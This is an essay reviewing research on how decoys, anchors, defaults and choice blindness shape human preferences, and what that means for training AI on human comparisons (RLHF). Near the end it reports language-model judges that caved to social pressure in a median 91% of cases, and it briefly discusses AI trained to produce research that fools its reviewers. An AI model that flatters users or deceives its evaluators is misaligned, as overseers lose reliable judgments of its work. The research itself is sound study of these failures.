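People can also see examples before anyone drafts the thing they want. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of finding out what people want, using 388 participants. Some wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions, or invented examples for them to judge. GPT-4 then used the paragraph or conversation to predict how each person would judge new cases.

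The three subjects were which online articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. For articles, GPT-4 might ask whether someone enjoyed reading about health, or describe an article about yoga and ask if it interested them.

The conversations gave better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in all three subjects, though the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. People generally found the conversations no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

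For email addresses, the paragraphs gave slightly worse predictions than no information. This may have been chance, but some people broke rules they had written. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

Like the studies of checklists, these results are stronger evidence for helping people write specifications than for asking them to approve plans. If the consultant asked the manager, "Would you take a building with no lift if it were 10% cheaper?", she could quickly tell him something she might have left out of a three-page brief.

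The questions could also influence her answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often people who had talked to GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph said "yes" to each of the new cases. They found no difference between the groups. This is reassuring, but the averages could also stay the same if the questions made some people stricter and others more lenient. GPT-4 also only asked questions and offered no draft of its own for people to accept.

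### Whether a draft reveals a want or replaces it

The person who accepted the .edu address had probably forgotten about universities when writing the rule. Nobody was trying to get .edu addresses accepted, and the example seems to have revealed a preference the person already had.

The practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns are harder to interpret. They may never have minded the odd exception and written "all" because it was simpler, in which case the outputs revealed what they already wanted. Or they may have wanted only proper nouns, seen that the model didn't reliably produce them, and come to think they had meant "most". If so, the outputs changed what they wanted to something the model could easily produce.

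They may also still want what they first asked for but have settled for less. This is sensible if the model can't do any better, but a mistake if a clearer instruction would have fixed the problem. The same could happen to the manager if she asks for a quiet building and the consultant shows her three noisy ones, and by the third visit she may be saying that she likes some noise.

Several observations could help to separate these explanations.

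Researchers could show half the graders outputs containing only proper nouns and the other half mixed outputs, then have everyone write a rule for a new system. If the outputs replace what people want, each group's rule should match the outputs it saw. But the rules could also differ because different outputs remind people of different things. To test for this, the researchers could then show each group the other's outputs. The two rules should become more alike if people had only needed reminding, but some of the difference should remain if the first outputs had changed what they wanted.

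Someone who relaxed the rule could choose between two outputs that were equally good except that one contained only proper nouns. If she chose that one, she still wanted what she had first asked for and had only lowered her demands. If she didn't care which she got, she had either stopped wanting it or never wanted it much.

Counting the revisions that favour the drafter is a useful check. A new criterion that rules out an existing draft makes more work for the drafter, so the draft can't have made that criterion easy to adopt. A looser reading of an old criterion allows the draft to pass. Shankar and colleagues saw both kinds of revision from the same five people, which suggests that drafts can reveal some wants while weakening others. If nearly all of the manager's revisions allow the consultant's existing plan to pass, she has reason to be suspicious, although she may just have learned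 what her budget will buy.

All of these are easier with a dated record of what the person wanted before she saw anything. Her memory won't be enough, because people often feel that they had a newly constructed preference all along.

Software developers who write specifications should have such a record, but it may not show why they changed their minds. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires users to be logged out after 30 minutes, for which an agent writes code that waits 60. An automatic check can find the mismatch, but not which number is wrong. The developer can correct the code or change the specification to 60. If she changes the specification, the file will look the same whether she realised that 30 minutes would annoy her users or just didn't want to send the agent back to fix the code.

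## How decoys, anchors and defaults shape what people choose

Nobody can tell from a single file whether the developer came to prefer 60 minutes or just gave in. Experimenters can learn more by showing similar people different options and comparing their choices. Many of their experiments vary one of three things that a drafter usually controls. A *decoy* is an inferior option that makes another option look better. An *anchor* is a number that people consider before naming their own. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person changes nothing, and it can be as slight as a box that is already ticked.

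### A beer that hardly anyone chooses

Imagine choosing a six-pack of beer when you know only the price and the average score from a blind taste test.

| Beer | Price | Taste score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | $1.80 | 50 |
| Better | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

When only the first two beers are on the shelf, either is a sensible choice. The third costs the same as the cheaper beer and tastes worse, so nobody who can have the cheaper beer should want it. But it costs less than the better beer. Researchers call this decoy "asymmetrically dominated" because the cheaper beer dominates it but the better beer doesn't.

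Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices like this among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets. Some students saw a decoy for one option, and others saw a decoy for the competing option. For example, a third beer at $3.00 with a score of 70 is worse than the better beer but not worse than the other, so adding it should lead more students to choose the better beer.

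Adding a decoy raised, by about 9 percentage points on average, the share of students choosing the option it was meant to help. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%. Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time.

These results broke a rule called *regularity*, which most mathematical models of choice had assumed. If set B contains everything in set A plus something extra, then for any option x in A:

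probability of choosing x from A ≥ probability of choosing x from B

A new option may take customers away from x, but it shouldn't bring x any new ones.

The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys. They chose the options that the decoys had favoured 56% of the time with the decoys and 53% without them. Excluding the few cases in which a student chose a decoy, students picked the same option both times in about 80% of cases. Huber and colleagues suspected that some were repeating their earlier answers, but others probably had a clear favourite that no decoy would have changed.

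The position of the decoy also mattered. Decoys that were worse on the favoured option's weak point, as in the beer table, raised its share by 13 percentage points. Decoys that were worse only on its strong point, such as a beer at $2.20 with a score of 50, raised it by 4. One explanation is that the first kind widens the range of scores. Adding a beer with a score of 40 makes the scores run from 40 to 70, so the better beer's 20-point lead looks smaller. But if that were the reason, a beer with a score of 30 should have worked even better, and decoys that extreme worked no better than moderate ones. Another possibility is that people compare options in pairs and find the cheaper beer and the decoy much the easiest pair to compare. The cheaper beer is clearly better than the decoy, which gives them a reason to choose it.

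Decoys may also push people more easily toward higher-quality options than toward lower-quality ones. In *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, Heath and Chatterjee (1995) combined earlier studies and found that decoys took more from lower-quality rivals than from higher-quality ones. Regularity failed only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. If the same pattern holds for offices, a consultant will find it easier to nudge the manager toward the expensive building than toward the cheap one.

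### Photographs, drinks and real purchases

People in these experiments saw only two numbers for each beer. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, asked whether decoys still work when people can see or taste what they are choosing. In several experiments, they presented the same options in two formats. In two of these experiments, people chose between gambles, with the chance of winning shown either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people chose a television, with picture quality shown either as a rating or as a photograph.

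| Option the decoy should help | Format | Chosen without decoy | Chosen with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | percentage | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | percentage | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoy worked only in the numerical formats. With photographs, it seemed to make people less likely to choose the television it was meant to promote. This effect could have been chance, and it did not recur in a much larger repeat with about 4,000 people.

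Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found the decoy effect in four of the five cases where every attribute was only a number, and in two of the five where the numbers came with a picture or description. They did not find it in any of the 27 where people tasted, touched or saw at least one attribute. In one of those studies, people tried cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tried a watery grape version. The watery drink should have made the normal grape more appealing, but 39% of the people who tried it chose normal grape, compared with 53% of those who didn't.

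The new study also failed to reproduce a famous demonstration with magazine subscriptions. The psychologist Dan Ariely had reported that adding a decoy, a print subscription at the same price as print and web together, raised the share of his MBA students choosing the combined offer from 32% to 84%. Among the picnickers tested in the new study, 26% chose the combined offer without the decoy and 23% with it.

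Huber and Simonson replied separately that a decoy can work only if people notice that another option beats it, and if it isn't so unpleasant that it spoils the choice. Some of the new decoys, such as a mouldy apple, arguably were that unpleasant. These are fair objections to particular studies, but in making them Huber and Simonson also concede that decoys need suitable conditions, which a drafter who isn't trying to manipulate anyone may seldom create.

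Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those conditions in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They fixed their methods and main analyses before collecting data from 2,293 people, most of whom chose 12 times among three versions of a product, such as apartments rated for size and location. The effect was robust overall. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or bar charts, but not on whether the layout grouped the information by option or by attribute. Bar charts still show size or location precisely, so these results don't contradict the ones with photographs and drinks.

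In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviews 460 tests of 15 such effects and counts the decoy effect among the best supported. He finds that most experiments are still unrealistic, above all because people don't pay for what they choose. Paying doesn't necessarily protect them, though, as Lang cites work by Lichters and colleagues in which the decoy effect was stronger in real purchases than in hypothetical ones. He also cites work by Fridman and colleagues in which it was weaker when people could try a sample. He notes that decoys worked best in Hasan's data when the decoy came first, the favoured option second and the rival third.

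Like the beers described by numbers, a relocation plan reaches the manager as a table, in this case of rents, floor areas and commuting times. The consultant decides the order of the columns. If he wants her to take the canal building, he can list it beside another building on the same canal with the same rent and a longer commute. The experiments suggest that this could decide her choice when the main options are closely matched. They also suggest that she could easily guard against it by visiting the buildings before choosing.

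### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Decoys affect the choice between plans. Anchors affect the numbers people state, so they are at least as much of a problem for specification.

In "Coherent Arbitrariness", Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it. The students had a real chance of having to buy at the prices they named.

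Students with higher numbers offered more. Those in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the rare wine than for the ordinary one, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The students seem to have taken their general price level from an irrelevant number and then adjusted it sensibly for each product.

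In a second experiment, people listened to an annoying noise. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept. On average, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents and the 10-cent group for about 40.

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these experiments. *Anchoring and cognitive ability* (Bergman and colleagues, 2010) reproduced the effect with products, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found at most weak effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with noises and found an effect about half as large, which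 could have been due to chance. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) found no detectable effect in a large sample of people who were asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price.

Not every stray number will triple what someone is willing to pay. But when a consultant mentions an asking rent, the number looks like information rather than something random. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house in Tucson and value it. The agents received information packs that differed in the listing price. Those who saw a higher listing price gave higher valuations, although few of them said it had been a main consideration.

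If the manager's preferences resemble those of the MBA students, she can trust her ranking of the buildings more than her maximum rent. She could look up what similar firms pay before she talks to the consultant, or base her limit on her budget, which doesn't depend on what he says first.

Experience helps stabilise people's preferences, but some kinds help more than others. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) also used annoying noises, because people don't usually have settled tastes in them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the points people earned for listening. Before the main task, some of the 84 participants read descriptions of noises, some also heard them, and some chose between pairs. For one group, each pair required a trade-off, such as more points for a louder noise. For another, the two noises in each pair were identical, but one earned fewer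 points. Preferences stabilised fastest after choices that involved trade-offs.

The manager therefore learns little about what she wants from seeing an obviously inferior plan, even if it makes her decision feel easier. She would learn more from comparing two good plans with different strengths. But even a stable preference may not be one she had all along, which was also the objection to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. On Ariely's account, a person can start with an arbitrary price and then set other prices that are consistent with it.

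### How a slight lean becomes a firm preference

Decoys and anchors come from outside. People also influence their own preferences while they decide, according to Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. Their account borrows from computer models in which connected units strengthen or weaken one another until the whole network settles. Applied to a choice between two jobs, it works like this:

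1. Each attribute, such as a short commute or a high salary, supports one of the jobs.
2. Something gives one job a slight lead.
3. The influence also runs backwards. As the person leans towards a job, its good points seem more valuable and its bad points seem less serious, while the reverse happens to the other job.
4. These new valuations increase the lead, which changes the valuations again.
5. The process stops when nearly everything seems to favour the same job, and the person chooses it with confidence.

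To test this, 80 students first rated the desirability and importance of different job features, before they knew of any offers. After an unrelated task, they read about two offers. A company called Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but a slightly low salary and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered $40,800 and more holiday, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. For half the students, Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best was in a dull industrial area. For the other half, the locations were swapped.

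The location decided most of the choices. When Splendor had the good location, 92% chose it, and when it had the bad one, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. When the students rated the features again, they rated those of the job they had chosen more favourably than before and those of the other job less favourably. A lively neighbourhood gave them a good reason to choose a job, but no reason to change how they rated its other features, such as a cubicle.

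In a second experiment, also with 80 students, Simon and colleagues tested whether the shift happens before people commit. They left out the location and told the students to wait, because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs. While waiting, the students rated the features again and then said which way they were leaning. The researchers combined each person's desirability ratings into a score between −1 and 1, where a higher score means the person rated Splendor's features more favourably.

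| | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Chose Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The evidence that students shifted on this score while they waited, before committing to a choice, comes mainly from those who went on to choose Bonnie's Best. Those who chose Splendor changed very little, and that change could have been chance.

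Imprecise ratings could also explain part of the result. A student who hates commuting may have understated this the first time. If she then chooses the job with the short commute and rates short commutes higher, her ratings will seem to have followed her choice when she has only reported her view more accurately. The random location in the first experiment reduces this problem because it gave many students a reason for their choice that was unrelated to their earlier ratings. The problem remains to some extent because the researchers compared students by the job they chose, not by the location they saw.

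If the account is right, a decoy or a default may need to supply only the slight lead in step 2, and the manager would complete the remaining steps herself. By the time she signs, she could sincerely believe that she never cared much about parking, so asking her whether she is sure would tell the consultant little. Simon and colleagues suggest using formal weighting as a benchmark for how far someone's preferences moved while she decided. This is another reason to keep a dated record of what she first wanted.

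### Living wills

The stakes in all of these experiments were low. Living wills involve life-and-death decisions, and researchers have studied them both as written specifications and as forms with a default option.

In a living will, a person states which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide. She is specifying a plan for a situation she has never been in. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will*, argue that living wills rarely work, and list what would have to go right. People must write one, know what they will want, and say it clearly. The document must then reach the people treating them, who must understand and follow it.

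Each step that a living will depends on often fails. Fagerlin and Schneider report that only about 18% of Americans had one. In one study they cite, 62% of people with a living will did not give it to their doctor. Nearly a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed within periods as short as two years. In another study, 201 elderly people considered the same treatment under different descriptions. They accepted it 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing form, and 30% when it was positive, and 77% of them changed their minds at least once.

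Even a clear document may not help much. In a randomised trial, relatives or friends whom older patients had chosen to speak for them tried to predict the patients' wishes. Those who had seen the patient's living will were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

Some of these failures matter little to an office manager, because she can make sure her brief reaches the consultant and will be there in May to correct it. The unstable preferences are more relevant to her. Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that people instead appoint someone to decide for them when the time comes. This replaces a specification with approval by a proxy, who at least knows what the illness is and what the doctors are proposing.

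But a form can also influence the person who fills it in. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Halpern and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of an advance directive. One version had care aimed at comfort already ticked, another had care aimed at prolonging life already ticked, and the third had no ticks. Patients could change any answer. *Effect of Default Options in Advance Directives on Hospital-Free Days and Care Choices Among Seriously Ill Patients* (2020) reports a larger trial, in which Halpern and colleagues used the same three versions with 515 patients.

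| Version of the form | Chose comfort, 2013 | Chose comfort, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort already ticked | 77% | 64% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% | 49% |
| Prolonging life already ticked | 43% | 38% |

In the first trial, the choice of form changed the answers of 34 patients in every 100. Roughly two-thirds would probably have given the same answer on either pre-ticked form, including the 43% who crossed out a tick for prolonging life. So most patients had a preference strong enough to override a pre-ticked answer, though on this subject we might hope that everyone had one.

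The researchers then told the patients about the default and let them change their answers, but only two did. The patients may have been content with what they had chosen, whatever had prompted it, or they may have come to prefer it, as the account of shifting valuations would predict. The offer also had a default, because a patient who did nothing kept the form she had just completed. Giving everyone a blank form a month later would have been a stronger test.

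The figures for 2020 cover only the 264 patients who returned a valid form. When the researchers counted everyone else as not choosing comfort, the differences shrank and could have been due to chance. Over a median follow-up of 18 months, they found no sign that the forms affected patients' quality of life, their time alive and out of hospital, or how often they went into intensive care. This is reassuring for anyone worried about the ticks, but it also supports Fagerlin and Schneider's doubts about whether the documents achieve anything.

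A patient might reasonably read a tick as medical advice and follow it because she trusts the hospital. In these trials that trust would have been misplaced, since the researchers assigned the ticks at random. The manager is in a similar position when the consultant's form comes with "five-year lease" already selected. The consultant could have chosen that option because it suits a firm of forty people, or because it pays him the most commission.

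### Steering someone whose preferences never change

A drafter who controls what people vote on or approve can get his way without changing anyone's preferences. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a simple case in 1978, in which one side makes a single proposal and the other can only accept it or keep the status quo.

Suppose the manager's ideal office is 600 square metres, and she dislikes one that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. If she rejects the consultant's plan, the firm goes to a temporary office of 450 square metres, which is 150 too small. She will therefore accept any plan between 450 and 750. A consultant whose fee rises with floor area can bring her a single plan for 740, and she'll be right to approve it.

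With several approvers, the order of the votes can be enough. Imagine three partners with fixed rankings:

- The first prefers canal to station, and station to mill.
- The second prefers station to mill, and mill to canal.
- The third prefers mill to canal, and canal to station.

Canal beats station by two votes to one, station beats mill, and mill beats canal. If the partners vote on two buildings and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any building win by leaving it until last.

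Decoys, anchors and defaults add to this power because they can change what people want. The manager who accepts 740 square metres would still say that she prefers 600, and she could get it if a second consultant offered it. But if the options change her preference, she may no longer want what she would have asked for. Offering more plans is a good remedy when the one she wants is missing, but it could distort her preference further if one of them is a decoy.

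### Whether the approval still counts

If the manager chose the station building only because of what was shown beside it, it's unclear whether her approval is any evidence of what is good for her. Economists who once inferred people's interests directly from their choices have had to answer this question, and they disagree about the answer.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard but use only the consistent part of it. They rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any framing. "Framing" here means any feature of the situation that shouldn't matter, such as which box is already ticked.

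Suppose the manager faces four sets of plans, and the mill building is much like the station building but worse.

| Plans shown | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Canal, station | Canal |
| Canal, mill | Canal |
| Station, mill | Station |
| Canal, station, mill | Station |

She never chooses the mill when either of the others is available, so the test ranks both above it. But she chose the canal when there were two plans and the station when the mill was added, so the test does not rank the canal against the station, which is the decision she actually faces.

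Each new framing can remove a ranking but cannot add one. If she sees canal and mill again with the mill already ticked, and leaves the tick alone, canal no longer ranks above mill either. Many pairs will therefore stay unranked in areas where preferences are easily swayed. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake, for example if she thought the mill had a lift, and this restores some rankings. It doesn't help much with the living wills, because no patient misunderstood what "comfort" meant, and it isn't obvious which of the three forms was misleading.

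Before signing, the manager can still run a rough version of the test by removing the worst plan, reordering the rest, clearing any pre-ticked boxes and choosing again. If her choice changes, it was a close one, and she could then decide based on rent.

Robert Sugden, who doubted that repeated auctions reveal people's true preferences, argues that a person's choices can deserve respect even if her preferences are inconsistent. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he says we should judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Someone may want to be free to have whatever she turns out to want, even if she can't say in advance what that will be, and she may not want an expert to work out what she "really" prefers. On this view, the manager who picks the station building has used her freedom, and the choice is hers even if the mill influenced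 it.

This avoids the unranked pairs and treats her as an adult. It also gives her a legitimate complaint against a consultant who knows of forty suitable buildings and shows her three, but none about the decoy, because adding the mill took no opportunity away. Sugden developed his view mainly for markets, where a badly served customer can go to a competitor. His view is less convincing when one drafter controls everything she sees.

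Payne and colleagues propose a "building code" that judges a choice by how soundly the person constructed it, which is possible even when there is no earlier preference to compare it with. The code is meant to prevent faults such as considering too few objectives, giving too much weight to whatever is most prominent, avoiding difficult trade-offs, and letting the form of the question determine the answer. The manager might follow it by listing her objectives before she sees any buildings, comparing several buildings that differ in important ways, checking the usual range of each unfamiliar number, stating what she would give up for a shorter commute, and answering in more than one format.

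Much of the evidence on decoys and defaults fits this approach. A decoy works partly by offering an easy comparison in place of the hard one that the code requires. A pre-ticked box lets a patient finish the form without weighing comfort against time, whereas the code would have someone ask her about both.

Constructing a preference soundly doesn't guarantee a single answer. Two managers with the same tastes could both follow the code correctly, start from different listings and end up in different buildings. Following the code also takes time, so it suits choosing a ten-year lease better than ordering chairs. The drafter often designs the procedure too. If the consultant writes the questions, chooses the comparison buildings and supplies the usual ranges, the manager needs someone other than the consultant to check that he has followed the code.

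## Training AI on human comparisons instead of a written goal

The relocation consultant needs the manager's approval once, whereas AI developers collect thousands of human judgments of AI outputs and train systems on them. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), aims to produce a system whose outputs people rate or choose as better. Whatever sways those judgments can therefore also end up in the system.

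Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a *reward function*, a formula that scores what the system does. The system tries different actions and gradually does more of what scores well. Specifying a goal this way leaves little room for error, because training pushes the system towards a high score even where the score departs from what the formula's author meant.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

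Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One of the tasks was a backflip by a simulated robot. It worked like this:

1. The robot moves about, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
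3. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick.
4. The robot trains to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while it practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that depended on its height and movement. The robot trained with that function also did a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

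To get from choices to scores, the researchers assumed that a bigger difference in score makes a choice more likely. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, then:

probability of choosing clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If clip 1 scores 3 and clip 2 scores 2, the person should choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same percentage. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

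Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −log(the probability the model gave it). In the example, choosing clip 1 adds 0.31 and choosing clip 2 adds 1.31, so less probable choices change the scores more. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never goes above 95%.

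This is an impressive result for recognition, but the person who watched the clips already knew what a backflip was. For the other tasks, Christiano and colleagues gave the people judging the clips a one- or two-sentence description. The comparisons turned a goal that people could easily state into one that a machine could use, but they did not help anyone find out what they wanted.

Language models are a harder case. People compare two written answers, often by how helpful or harmless they are, and there may be no equivalent of a backflip to check the answers against. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) writes that about 50,000 comparisons were enough to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People preferred it to the untrained model by as much as they would have preferred a model over 100 times the size. But this result measures approval, so it doesn't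 show whether the approval was well founded.

The formula also has no term for how the question was asked. It gives each answer a score and treats anything else that affects a choice as random error. Averaging many choices removes random error, but if people construct their preferences from the wording and the options in front of them, averaging doesn't remove the influence those had on everyone.

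### Whether judging is easier than doing

Leike gives a general reason to rely on human judgment: evaluation is easier than generation. He points out that most computer scientists believe many mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play. It's also much easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one, and a company can assess an employee in far less time than it takes to do the job.

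He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers do seem to detect something about quality, but much less than the 77% figure suggests.

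The principle has exceptions, some of which Leike lists. It's easier to write your own signature than to check whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers can't tell what is in a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, so many poor ones are sold. In a mathematical example, it's easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

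The most serious exceptions arise when someone is trying to pass the evaluation. In an online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objects that training AI systems to produce research that looks promising to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Evaluation may then be no easier than generation. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Someone replies that it's very unclear how big a problem this would be for such research.

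Leike accepts part of the objection. He warns that deliberately planted flaws are much harder to find than accidental ones, and that rewriting a suspicious program could be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it. He is more hopeful about helping reviewers. In one OpenAI study, people found 50% more flaws in a text when a model suggested criticisms.

Both sides are arguing about effort and skill, not about how firmly people hold their preferences. In football and mathematics, everyone agrees on what counts as success, and the question is whether an outsider can recognize it. If evaluation is easier than generation, the manager has a reason to let the consultant draft the removal schedule, but that doesn't mean her liking for the canal building will last.

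### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on how firmly people hold a preference they have just expressed. They asked people to choose between two photographed faces and explain the choice. In some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, so people had to explain why they had picked the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

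People could miss a swap because they forget what they chose. Someone who finds two faces about equally attractive has little reason to remember which one she picked. People did better on moral questions, noticing between a third and a half of the swaps, but many who missed a swap then defended the opposite of what they had said.

Later studies by members of the same group are harder to explain by memory. When people later chose between faces, they were more likely to pick the ones they believed they had chosen before. Secretly reversing people's answers to political questions also shifted their voting intentions. So people can come to prefer something because they believe they already preferred it.

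In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the same kind of test on AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a new page that showed only the answer they had selected. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected.

People detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

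People may have noticed more swaps than the study recorded. The study counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that the answer wasn't the one they had selected, so someone who only criticised the answer counted as having missed it. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning the swap. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had reported none but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers may also be reluctant to tell an employer that its website is broken.

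It's also unclear how much this affects real training data, because nobody swaps the answers there. The computer records each choice as the person makes it, so forgetting it a moment later does no harm. It may be more troubling that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of these pairs must have been close in quality, or people must have wanted different things from the answers.

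Choice blindness matters more for the manager after the meeting. If she picks the canal plan on Tuesday and Friday's contract describes a different floor, she may sign it and sincerely explain why she prefers that floor. She can protect herself by keeping a copy of the plan she chose.

### AI judges and corrupted labels

Developers sometimes use language models instead of people as judges, so Wu's second experiment tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked an answer, usually with reasons. The experimenter then thanked it as if it had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

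Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the conversation contained no written reasons, four models accepted it significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

Social pressure was much more effective at changing the models' verdicts. The experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested reconsidering. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91%. These models are now well behind the best ones, and it may also be reasonable for a model to defer to the user when the two answers are close. But if a developer mentions which answer she prefers, the model's agreement is poor evidence that she was right.

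Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of them, and trained two small models on the result. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. But accuracy, the usual measure of how often a model ranks a pair the same way people did, changed little. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

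With enough data, random labelling mistakes shrink the gap between two answers' scores without reversing their order. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A falls to (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 62%. The difference in scores that fits this share is about a third of what it was, but A still scores higher.

Mistakes do more harm when they are concentrated on close pairs. The table shows how often the smaller model and a model trained on the original labels ranked two answers in opposite orders.

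| Labels swapped | Pairs ranked the other way |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, only the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, only the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Experiments on decoys and wording suggest that people are easiest to sway when two options are close. So the amount of error in the labels may matter less than which comparisons it affects.

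Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question. When half the labels were wrong, the picks were no better than random ones, as expected, because swapping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. But the scores from the model trained on those labels kept rising as it had more answers to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the system was improving.

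### Answers that may not express a preference

Wu created the errors deliberately. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of unstable preferences in existing data. In one dataset, people had rated AI answers from 0 to 100, sometimes rating the same exchange more than once. The researchers took 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points and sorted them into four categories.

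| Category | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no preference to report) | 25 | a polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | the AI repeats the user's message back | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | the AI agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

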